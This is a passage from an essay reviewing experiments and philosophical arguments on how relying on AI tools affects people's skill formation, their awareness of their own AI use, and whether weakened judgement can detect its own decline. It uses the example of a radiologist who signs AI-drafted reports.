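The evidence is stronger for people who are learning something new, because researchers have randomly assigned learners to work with or without AI. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students learned a new mathematical concept, practising either without AI or with one of two AI tools. One tool would solve the practice problems for them. Students who had it did better on those problems than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took without AI. The other tool was a tutor that probed what students knew and filled in gaps without giving them the answers. Students who used it did no worse on the test than those who had practised without AI.

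A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that the first tool was helping. In office work, a manager similarly sees a new employee's finished work but seldom sees what the employee could have done alone.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years of experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, which none of them had used before. Trio is a library, or package of ready-made code, that helps a program do several things at once. Half of the programmers could ask an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood Trio's concepts, could read code that used it, and could find errors in that code.

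The programmers with AI scored 17 per cent lower, which Shen and Tamkin equate to two grade points. They didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant. A newer assistant might save more time, but it wouldn't obviously help people learn more, since GPT-4o could already do the whole task. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them themselves.

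None of these programmers lost a skill they already had. The experiment measured what they learned in a single session, and they were told to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged them to let the AI do the work. They might have taken more care to understand the library with more time or if they expected to use it again. But many people at work also have deadlines and use a tool only once or twice, so these conditions are not unusual.

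People also seem to learn less about a subject when AI gathers the information for them. In an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025) that Cash and colleagues describe, participants read up on a topic with either an AI or Google search, then wrote advice for a friend without help. Those who had used the AI spent less time learning, learned less and gave less helpful advice. The Google users had to open several pages and combine what they found, whereas the AI did this for the other group.

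### Ways of using AI that preserve skill

The results for the tutor in the mathematics experiment suggest that harm to learning depends on which part of the work AI does. Shen and Tamkin looked at this more closely by watching recordings of every participant's screen, and found six patterns of AI use. In three of them, programmers kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking for explanations or asking only about concepts, and these groups averaged 65 to 86 per cent on the quiz. The other three groups averaged 24 to 39 per cent.

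Letting the AI do more of the work didn't always save time. The group that scored 86 per cent took 24 minutes on average, while the group that scored 24 per cent took 31. The fastest group scored 39 per cent and took 19.5 minutes, less than five minutes faster than the group that scored 86 per cent.

These differences are weaker evidence than the overall comparison, because the programmers chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more skilled. On average, only four or five people followed each pattern. The mathematics experiment is better evidence, since the researchers decided which students got the tutor. Cash and colleagues also cite preliminary findings that people do better later, without AI, if they have used it for feedback on their own work or for examples to imitate. One of these studies found that AI improved people's writing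 skill even though it reduced their effort, so less effort doesn't always mean less learning.

The obvious way for people to keep skills they already have is to practise them. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Operators may welcome the chance to take control. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual.

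Practice on a few standard faults may not prepare people for unfamiliar ones. Seven of the pilots in the 747 simulator said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had pointed out that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of. She recommended training operators in general problem-solving strategies, because set responses to known faults would not be enough.

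### Specific skills and basic abilities

A person who loses one skill by relying on AI might still think as well as ever about everything else. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills learned for particular tasks, such as arithmetic or flying, from basic cognitive abilities used in many tasks, such as working memory and selective attention. They expect that handing a task over entirely will erode the skill or stop it from forming, but that basic abilities will hold up better.

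Their main reason is that basic abilities are hard to change. People who train on memory or attention tasks get better at those tasks but barely improve at others. This evidence is indirect, because an ability that extra practice can't raise might still decline if people used it much less. Most people already use their memory and attention all day, so an extra half-hour of training may add little. But for the same reason, someone who gives one task to AI still exercises these abilities on everything else. The argument is more convincing for a radiologist who uses AI on chest scans than for someone who hands over most of their thinking for years. Cash and colleagues note that schooling does seem to improve basic abilities modestly, and they leave open whether long-term use of AI, or heavy use in early childhood, could affect these abilities.

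Professional judgement is probably more like the skills, because so much of it is knowledge of a particular field. Several of the 747 pilots didn't think to compare one altimeter with another, a habit that pilots learn and can lose, though nothing suggests that they had poor memories or short attention spans in general. People could become worse at judging the matters they delegate even if AI leaves their basic abilities intact.

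### When does losing a skill matter?

People can sensibly let some skills fade if a system is accurate and always available. Bainbridge's discussion of plant failures suggests that people can tell whether a skill is still worth keeping by asking what would happen if the system stopped.

Some processes can shut down with little loss, so nobody needs the skill to take over. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so a person or another machine has to keep it flying. Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for even an expert to work out what is happening. Bainbridge thought that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to such failures, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Human skill is therefore most valuable as a backup when a failure is slow enough for a person to handle but waiting for a repair would do serious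 harm. If a hospital's scan-reading program breaks down for an afternoon, routine scans can wait, but a car crash victim's scan can't. The hospital needs enough radiologists who can read emergency scans unaided, though not every radiologist has to keep up every skill.

A system can also be always available and still give wrong answers, so people still need to check it. The person checking may not need every skill the task once required. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because programmers can easily correct syntax errors with AI or a web search. They tested understanding, reading and finding errors because people need these skills to supervise AI-written code. The programmers who had used AI did worse on all three.

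Even people who have kept their skills can't verify each decision as it happens if a computer decides faster than they can and takes more into account. Bainbridge concluded that an operator could then judge only whether the decisions looked acceptable. Operators who have never done the work themselves may not know what an acceptable result looks like.

Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because they give operators the least practice. A hospital whose radiologists all learned to read scans before it adopted the program may not notice this effect for years. But it has to decide which skills trainees should learn without the program while it still has radiologists who can teach them.

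## Do people notice how much they have handed over?

People can decide to keep a skill in practice only if they notice they have stopped using it. They may be wrong about how often they use a system, what they use it for, how much it helps them, or how well they would do without it. Someone can be wrong about one of these and right about the rest. For example, a programmer may know exactly how often she uses an AI assistant but be wrong about whether it saves her time.

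### Expected and actual use

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 498 US adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message to a party guest. Participants could use or ignore a chatbot based on GPT-4o below the answer box. People in a separate sample said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI.

| Tasks | How often people said they would prefer AI | How often people used AI |
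|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 47% |
| Easy versions | 20% | 38% |
| Difficult versions | 46% | 57% |

On five of the tasks, about 2 per cent of people said they would use AI, but 21 to 54 per cent of those who did the tasks used it.

The experiment is good evidence that people use AI on simple tasks more often than their stated preferences suggest, but it doesn't show that they are unaware of how much they use it, as the researchers conclude they are. The researchers used separate samples so that participants wouldn't change their behaviour to match what they had said, which means they couldn't compare what any one person said with what that person did. They also asked for a preference rather than a forecast, and someone may prefer to do a sum herself but knowingly use a chatbot that is right in front of her. Finally, they counted a single prompt as use, even if the participant was only curious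 or wanted to check an answer.

The evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves is stronger. In a second experiment, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, some with AI and some without. On average, people expected AI to save 56 seconds per task. The actual saving was about 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be due to chance. On the easy versions, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without it. Much of the extra time went into writing prompts, although 41 per cent of the prompts were just copied instructions. People predicted accurately how long they would need without AI (99 seconds, compared with an actual 94), so the error was mainly in their predictions of how long they would need with it.

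All of these tasks take less than five minutes, so the results are weak evidence about longer work, where a chatbot can save more time.

### What people ask AI to do

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people's beliefs about how they use AI with their chat histories. It focused on personal questions that have no answer key, and distinguished asking an AI to settle such a question from asking for help settling it oneself.

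| Purpose | Asking the AI to settle it | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Does this message mean she is upset? | How else could I read this message? |
| Judging | Was my manager unfair to me? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing | What should I do this evening? | What are my options this evening? |
| Writing | Write a text to cancel dinner | Make my draft warmer |

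Participants first ranked these eight kinds of use by how often they thought they did each one. They then uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories to a tool that used an AI to sort the messages. The 52 participants contributed about 141,000 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named which of the eight kinds of use was their most frequent, while random guessing would have been right for six or seven. Participants tended to overestimate how often they asked for help and underestimate how often they asked the AI to settle something. As a group, they thought asking the AI to choose for them was their fourth most common use, but it was the most common in their messages. They ranked asking for considerations and different perspectives second, but it was second to last.

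After seeing charts of their own use, 35 participants expressed surprise in their written comments. One wrote, "I did not realize how much I guess I rely on the AI". When participants compared their use with their ideal, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less.

These numbers may not hold for AI users in general. Participants had to use AI regularly for personal questions and have had more than 50 conversations with it. Of the 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. People who were already uneasy about their use may have been more eager to see an analysis of it, and people with embarrassing histories may have dropped out.

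The sorting was also imperfect. Two researchers classified a sample of 219 messages and agreed with the AI a little over 70 per cent of the time. Some participants may therefore have remembered their use correctly and received a wrong analysis, although 51 of the 52 accepted it as accurate. The labels may also have added to their discomfort, since few people would be proud of the kind of use labelled "Tell me what to think or do". The other kind was labelled "Help me work it out myself".

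A chat history also records what people asked for, which isn't always what they handed over. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, reads that she should, and realises that she wants to stay, she has kept control of the decision. Someone who asks only for options but always takes the first one may have handed over most of that control.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

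Software developers similarly misjudged how much time AI saved them on real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI.

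The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent, but even a 2 per cent slowdown would mean the developers were wrong to think AI had sped them up. Finishing the tasks barely changed their minds. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

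Newer tools probably save developers time. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent among the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase) and 4 per cent among the new ones (from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase).

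METR calls these results unreliable, mainly because it had trouble getting people to work without AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so the true saving may be larger than the estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers.

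Refusing to work without AI isn't necessarily a sign of lost skill or bad judgement. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but 2 hours with it, which was sensible if that estimate was right. But a developer who never works without AI has no recent experience to check such estimates against. A returning developer who still believed that AI saved her 20 per cent of her time would now be roughly right, but only because the tools had improved, since she would have believed the same when they were slowing her down.

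### Mistaking help for ability

People in these studies misjudged how much they used AI or how much time it saved. People also misjudge how well they do with its help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. They got about 13 right, three more than people without AI in earlier research, but thought they had got about 17.

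Without AI, the people who do worst on such tests usually overestimate themselves the most, which is called the Dunning–Kruger effect. This effect disappeared with AI, perhaps because ChatGPT helped so much that scores depended less on each person's own ability. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but less accurate in judging their own performance. A second study of 452 people, which included a group without AI and paid participants for judging their performance accurately, had similar results.

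People are often overconfident even without AI, so AI may not be the cause when they overestimate how well they did with it. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 128 people make 20 predictions about strangers' incomes without AI, and classified 90.6 per cent of the participants as overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues' main result, which concerns how well people thought they had done with ChatGPT, shows that people can misjudge joint work, but not that they had overlooked a loss of skill.

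Fisher describes nine experiments he conducted with Goddu and Keil (2015), in which people who searched online came to count information they could look up as their own knowledge. After searching for explanations, people thought they would be better at answering unrelated questions, even though the searches couldn't have taught them those answers. This extra confidence remained when the researchers controlled for the time people spent and for what they read, and they ruled out general overconfidence as the cause.

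In four experiments reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the finding that people who had searched online for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who had read the same explanations without searching.

AI advice can also raise people's confidence in themselves, as it did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. In one experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 300 people planned events, and a randomly chosen group received AI advice. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. Some of this added confidence may have been justified, since people who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans. But the researchers had deliberately left an important step out of the advice, and the people who relied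 on it often didn't notice.

### Why people may not notice

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people fail to notice how much they have delegated or how much skill they have lost, some much better supported by evidence than others.

When a person and a program work together, good results can hide a decline in the person's skill. Suppose the skilled radiologist checks every draft from the 95 per cent program and catches half of its errors. On the earlier figures, about 35 of every 1,000 reports then go out wrong. If she falls out of practice and catches only a fifth of the errors, about 50 go out wrong. She now catches three-fifths fewer errors, but the share of correct reports has fallen only from about 96.5 to 95 per cent. She could notice that drop only if she found out about the 15 extra mistakes.

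Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Against Deskilling* that the students who learned less with AI in Bastani and colleagues' mathematics experiment did not recognise their decline.

The claim that experts don't notice how much they have handed over still rests mostly on argument. Psychologists have pointed out that someone who gives up a task altogether knows she is out of practice, whereas a surgeon who operates with an AI assistant still operates every week. Her operations go well, so she has little reason to ask which parts she could no longer do alone. The pilots in the 747 simulator knew that they no longer practised navigating by radio beacons, which fits the first half of this argument. Researchers could test the second half by asking experts who use an automated system to predict their scores just before a test without it.

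Asking people whether they feel less capable is a poor substitute for such a test. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers reporting harm. Only 21 were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The search ended in August 2025, so it missed the most recent work. If good results hide a decline from people, surveys will miss it too. Surveys could also find a decline that hasn't happened, because people who have read that AI is bad for their minds may blame it for ordinary memory lapses.

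Another explanation is that people mistake fluent text for their own understanding. A student who reads an AI's clear solution may feel that she could have produced it, and so may not count it as the AI's work. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites research by Koriat and Bjork (2005), who found that people were strongly overconfident when material felt fluent. We can reasonably expect the same of chatbots, which write fluently about almost anything, but the older experiments didn't test them. Fluency also can't fully explain the effect of internet searches. Both groups in Eliseev and Marsh's comparison read the same explanations, so the act of searching seems to have raised people's confidence further.

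People may also misremember whose idea something was. A manager who asks a chatbot for five plans, rejects four and edits the fifth may remember the whole plan as hers a month later. *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis of research on frequent internet searching, concludes that people can lose track of what they know and what they have stored online. This makes the manager's mistake plausible, but the finding is about where people keep information, not who proposed a plan. Participants in the chat-history study remembered asking for help with their thinking more often than they had, and forgot how often they had asked for a decision. They may have misremembered whose ideas they were using, or they may have preferred to see themselves as people who think things through.

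Finally, each change may be too small to notice. Suppose the radiologist spends four minutes on each scan when she starts using the program, and 1 per cent less time each day than the day before. The daily drop is never more than 2.4 seconds per scan, which she could hardly feel, but after 230 working days she spends only about 24 seconds on each scan. If she compares today with last week, she will conclude that she works much as she always has.

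Some evidence suggests that delegation grows in this way. In a third experiment by Yu, Cheng and colleagues, people who had to use AI on two tasks chose it for 44.5 per cent of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7 per cent among people who had done the first two tasks alone. Those who had to use AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although on average it was. The experiment covered a single session, so the effect might not last. Among the 52 chat users' personal questions, the share that asked an AI to settle something rose fairly steadily between 2022 and 2026.

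Cheng and colleagues suggest that people don't notice how much they use AI because their use grows slowly. They didn't test this explanation. Their participants described their use only once, and may have been just as wrong about it in the first month. Researchers could test it by comparing people whose use rose suddenly, say after an employer bought an AI system, with people who reached the same level over several years. If slow growth is the reason, the first group should describe their use more accurately.

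### When people see their own records

Some people judge their own AI use accurately, and some want to change it after seeing a record. In the chat-history study, 17 of the 52 participants expressed no surprise, and nearly half were content with how much they used AI. When the researchers asked for one change they would make, 19 said they intended to rely less on AI to settle personal questions, while seven wanted to use AI more. The study ended there, so nobody knows whether they followed through.

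Maier and colleagues measured behaviour in an experiment in which 704 people practised arithmetic with fractions and then took a test without AI. During practice, most of them could use an assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers only on request. Some of these people saw messages between exercises about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the complete answer to an exercise, and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about half. People who had just asked for a complete answer did so again on the next exercise 56 per cent of the time if they saw the messages and 70 per cent if they didn't. Other participants, who earned more points for using less help, consulted the assistant less often overall, but the researchers found no clear effect on their requests for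 complete answers or their test scores.

The evidence for the message is fairly weak, because the confidence interval for each effect extends to no effect. There was also little lost learning for the message to recover. People who had the assistant without messages or points got 62 per cent of the test questions right, compared with 65 per cent for people who had practised without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

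The message changed what people did without measurably improving how well they judged their own answers. In a second study, Cau and Spano instead told 159 people whether they were overconfident, underconfident or about right. Among those who then continued without AI, this feedback alone improved neither the accuracy of later decisions nor how well confidence matched accuracy. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is loose. One plausible reason for the difference is that a student who learns she asked for the complete answer on six of the last nine exercises can try the next one herself, while learning only that she is overconfident doesn't tell her which of her answers to doubt.

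## Can weakened judgement detect its own weakening?

A student can count how often she asked an AI for the complete answer. It is harder for her to know whether she asked too often, because that depends on how she would have done alone. If asking has also made her worse at telling good answers from bad ones, thinking it over may not help. A sceptic could turn this worry into an argument with three premises:

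1. To know whether she defers too much, a person must know how often she would have been right in the cases where she deferred.
2. She can learn this only by judging those cases herself or by seeing how they turned out.
3. Deferring weakens her ability to judge the cases, and it leaves no record of what she would have decided.

The sceptic concludes that she can't tell by her own judgement whether she defers too much when outcomes stay hidden, come late or depend on values. Her conclusion goes further than the studies of self-report, which found that people often misjudge their own use of AI. It implies that in some matters even careful people could not judge better by trying.

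### When deferring costs nothing

A person can sometimes judge whether to defer to a program without knowing how accurate she would be on her own. If a program reads 999 of every 1,000 scans correctly, a radiologist could improve at most one report in a thousand by reading them herself. If the program does no better than a coin toss, a radiologist with any skill at all would do better by reading the scans herself. She needs a good estimate of her own accuracy only when the program's accuracy falls within the plausible range of her own.

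In *The Problem of Authority* and earlier work, the philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, as Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, is that an authority is normally legitimate if people are likely to comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well may do better by obeying the board than by working out the right policy herself.

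Raz was writing about people and institutions that issue directives, but the comparison also works for a program that drafts reports. The radiologist already has reason to find tumours and avoid false alarms. With the earlier example's 99 per cent program, her checks would spoil more drafts than they corrected, so she serves her patients better by signing. She has given up real authority over the reports, but she has lost nothing that counts under this test.

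Raz added a second condition, that getting things right in the matter is more important than deciding for oneself. Patients with a suspicious scan mostly care whether the report is correct. Someone wondering whether to leave her job or her husband may have good reason to decide for herself, even if a chatbot would choose better. So a person can defer too much to a system that is right more often than she is, and the first premise leaves this out.

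Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's test gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. I might manage my money better if I obeyed my neighbour, but that wouldn't give her the right to command me. The objection matters more for governments than for scan programs, because the radiologist is asking only whether she loses anything by following the program, not whether she owes it obedience.

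Raz's test doesn't refute the sceptic, however, because Raz also required that people be able to know when its conditions hold. Otherwise, he wrote, their belief in the authority is "haphazard". Placani doubts that they can always know, because they may have no common scale for comparing a better result with the value of deciding for themselves, and it may be unclear what the better result would be. Both difficulties are greater when the decision is whether to leave a husband than when the task is to read a scan.

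### Learning about impairment from an altimeter

People can also learn that their judgement is unreliable without judging any cases or seeing the outcomes. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, or oxygen deprivation. Hypoxia can impair reasoning that still seems perfectly good to the pilot, who may even feel more confident and relaxed than usual. She gets a reason for doubt from her altimeter that she could not get by examining her own thoughts. Elga argues that she should become much less confident in her calculation, even if she did it correctly.

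*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) gives the example of a volunteer in an experiment who hears that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. She concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The researchers then tell her that her coffee contained a drug that affects 80 per cent of people. These people feel normal but almost always get such puzzles wrong, and many insist that they can see they are right.

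The volunteer's answer is correct, but its obviousness doesn't prove that she is immune, since people affected by the drug find their answers obvious too. Christensen argues that she has to set aside her original reasons, at least to some extent. If she sets them aside completely, she should be only about 20 per cent confident in her answer, because she has a 20 per cent chance of being immune and almost no chance of being right otherwise. A friend who hasn't taken the drug can work through the same puzzle and trust the result. For the same reason, a colleague who has never used the scan program may be able to check the radiologist's work when the radiologist can't safely check it herself.

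The radiologist has something like an altimeter if she knows how many months have passed since she last read a scan without first opening its draft. Elga assumes for simplicity that hypoxia doesn't affect how the pilot reasons about the news that she may be hypoxic, though in a real cockpit it might. The assumption is more plausible for the radiologist, because people who stop practising seem to lose particular skills rather than their general ability to think. She can still count months even if she has begun to miss faint tumours. The assumption would be less plausible for someone who hands over most of her thinking, including the question of whether she relies on AI too much.

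However, the radiologist learns much less from knowing how long she has relied on the program than the pilot learns from an altimeter. Pilots know that high altitude impairs people, but the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether months of AI use impair doctors at all. Long reliance gives her a reason to test herself, but she can't tell from it how much skill she has lost, if any.

It also doesn't show that she should defer less, because if her judgement has weakened, she has more reason to follow the program on the next scan, as well as a reason to practise. The pilot can descend or put on an oxygen mask, but the radiologist would take longer to recover a lost skill. If she hasn't lost any skill, doubting herself could lead her to sign a wrong draft she would otherwise have corrected. Christensen similarly acknowledges that someone who has reasoned perfectly, but has strong evidence that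 she hasn't, must give her own good reasons less weight than they deserve.

### Does judging a task take the same skill as doing it?

Hypoxia feels normal because of what it does to the brain, but lost skill might feel normal for a different reason. In 1999, Kruger and Dunning reported that the weakest performers on tests of logic, grammar and humour overrated themselves most, a pattern now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. The best performers slightly underestimated how they compared with others. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people need the same competence to recognise good work as to produce it. If they are right, people who lose a skill also become less able to notice that it has gone.

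Koch (2026) notes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that researchers still debate how to measure and interpret this effect. One statistical objection is that the pattern can appear even if everyone is equally good at judging themselves. Suppose everyone taking a test is equally able, so their scores differ only by luck, and everyone guesses that they did better than 65 per cent of the others. The bottom quarter actually did better than about 12 per cent on average, so they overestimate themselves by about 53 points. The top quarter did better than about 88 per cent, so they underestimate themselves by about 23 points. A graph of these results would look like Kruger and Dunning's finding, although the low scorers are no worse at judging themselves than the high scorers.

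So the explanation could be true, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it. A more direct test would check whether weaker performers are also worse at telling which of their own answers are wrong.

Even if people with poor skills can't recognise their individual mistakes, they may still be able to learn how good they are overall. A weak chess player may have no idea which move lost him the game, but he knows that he usually loses. A radiologist who can't see faint tumours won't find the ones she missed by looking again, but she can learn that she misses many of them if surgeons report back. Kruger and Dunning's explanation therefore supports the sceptic most where a person gets no outside feedback.

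Koch argues that AI changes the relationship between skill and self-assessment. A beginner's unaided essay usually shows her inexperience, but with AI she can produce one that looks like an expert's, and she may judge her own ability by it. Koch proposes tracking four things that can then diverge: the quality of the work, the person's understanding, her opinion of her own ability, and how well her confidence matches her accuracy.

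On Koch's account, people at every level of skill could overrate themselves. That would fit the finding by Fernandes and colleagues that overestimation no longer depended on performance when people used ChatGPT. Koch also cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after it was gone. If this is common, a radiologist who switches the program off will still be influenced by it when she judges how sure she is. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which Koch also describes, longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

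If Koch is right, experts who start out with a sound sense of their own ability could begin to misjudge it as soon as AI improved their results. On Kruger and Dunning's account, they would first have to lose their skill. But Koch expects the effect to be weaker in people who have other evidence of their competence, such as expertise or outside feedback. Koch's paper is a conceptual synthesis, and the studies behind it mostly cover logic questions, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office workers. Each study tests only part of the model, so the model is better treated as a hypothesis about experts than as a finding.

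### Checking judgement with the same judgement

Suppose the radiologist rereads 100 scans she has already signed, and the program's drafts for five of them were wrong. If she could still catch half of the program's errors, she would disagree with two or three drafts on average. If she could catch only a fifth, she would disagree with one on average, and if she could catch none, she would agree with all 100. Her past decisions will therefore look better to her as her judgement weakens, and full agreement could mean either that the program made no mistakes or that she can no longer see them.

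Christensen's example of a doctor who has been awake for 36 hours raises the same difficulty. When a nurse tells him how long he has been up, he becomes less confident in a diagnosis until he can carefully recheck his thinking. But if he rechecks it before he sleeps, he will be using the same tired mind.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines this kind of reasoning in its most general form. Someone might try to show that the senses are reliable by listing beliefs people formed by sight or hearing and counting how many were true. But she has to look or listen to find out which were true. Her premises don't include the claim that the senses are reliable, but she relies on it in practice whenever she accepts one of them. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, and it seemed to him to affect memory, introspection and reasoning as well.

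He didn't think this made such an argument worthless. Suppose people are justified in believing what they see unless they have a strong enough reason not to. Then they can be justified in accepting each premise without first proving that their eyes are reliable, and the premises can justify the conclusion. But the argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts her senses, because she has no reason to accept the premises.

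By the same reasoning, a radiologist with no cause for doubt could take some comfort from rereading her scans. But a radiologist who has just realised that she hasn't read a scan in full for a year has cause for doubt, and rereading them herself can't remove it, even though she is the one who needs a check.

A doctor can test her ability to spot faint tumours without relying on that ability, because a laboratory can examine tissue from a suspected tumour. She needs her eyes to read the laboratory's report, but she doesn't need to be good at spotting faint tumours. Alston's argument concerns sources of belief that nobody can test without using them, so it doesn't apply to her skill. Someone who wants to test her sense of fairness is in a worse position, because there is no laboratory test for fairness. She can ask other people, but they will use their own sense of fairness, and she will use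 hers to decide which of them to believe.

### Becoming a novice in one's own field

A radiologist who can no longer judge scans well is in much the same position as a patient who never could. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how novices can decide which experts to trust. His most promising answer is that some claims which only experts can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without understanding her methods, that she is an expert.

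The radiologist can assess the program by comparing its drafts with what surgeons and laboratories later find. She can also look for indirect signs, such as whether independent experts agree and whether anyone stands to gain from a particular answer. Goldman cites a review of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. She therefore has reason to give less weight to accuracy figures from the program's maker.

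To decide whether she defers too much, the radiologist also needs a track record of her own. She can build one while still deferring, although the third premise, that deferring leaves no such record, is usually true in ordinary work. On Raz's account, someone who accepts a directive as binding refrains from acting on the reasons it replaces, which doesn't stop her from forming her own opinion. The radiologist could write down her reading of an occasional scan before opening the program's draft, and still let the draft stand in the kinds of case where the program does better. Months later, she could compare both sets of readings with the outcomes, assessing her own as she would a stranger's. This would take time, but she wouldn't have to take back any authority.

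In *No Trespassing!*, Levy (2024) is less optimistic about track records. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not that the old ones needed replacing. A patient who recovers after following a program's advice can't tell from her recovery whether she needed the treatment. Levy accepts that people use signs like Goldman's to decide whom to trust, but argues that applying them well in a lasting dispute takes expertise. The experts may disagree about what counts as success, as epidemiologists and economists did over COVID lockdowns. People then rely on institutions they already trust to judge credentials and results.

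Levy's argument is strongest for disputes in which capable people contest the record itself. It is weaker when a biopsy settles whether a tumour was there. But a biopsy usually follows a suspicious report, so the radiologist may learn about false alarms fairly soon and about missed tumours only years later or not at all. It is therefore easier for her to learn from outcomes that she and the program raise too many alarms than that they miss too many tumours.

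### When the person's standards change too

So far, the radiologist's goal of finding tumours without raising false alarms has stayed the same. Suppose instead that a manager asks a chatbot every day whether her criticism of her staff is fair. At first she believes fairness means holding everyone to the same standard. Two years later she believes it means making allowances for people's circumstances, as the chatbot usually advises. She thinks she has learned something, but when she started she would have seen this change as surrendering her judgement.

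Elga's paper is mainly about changes of this kind. He imagines a scholar who tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford, goes to Oxford, and comes to hold a philosophical view he would have rejected at Harvard. In one version, both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students accept local experts' arguments more readily than those standards allow. The scholar should then lose confidence in his view, for the same reason as the pilot. In the other version, the universities teach different standards, and their students apply them perfectly. Elga argues that the scholar then has no special reason to doubt his view, and may reasonably think he was lucky to go to Oxford.

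Many people will find that answer too reassuring, and Elga admits that the case is unsettling. He replies that it raises only the general sceptical worry that any consistent set of beliefs might be mistaken. He adds that if nobody could reasonably stand by a judgement shaped by a coin toss, no reasonable person could ever learn that a coin toss had shaped how she judges, which is absurd. Philosophers disagree about such influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that, for some, discovering that you would have believed otherwise in a different community may be a reason for doubt.

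The manager could try to find out which of Elga's stories fits her by reconsidering some old cases without the chatbot. If she returns to her earlier verdicts, she has probably been deferring against her own standards. If she stands by the new verdicts, her standards have probably changed. On Elga's view, that change alone gives her no reason to return to her old standards.

Neither her earlier self nor her present self seems fit to judge whether she surrendered anything. The earlier self would count almost any education that changed her standards as surrender, while the present self would never count manipulation as surrender if it had succeeded completely.

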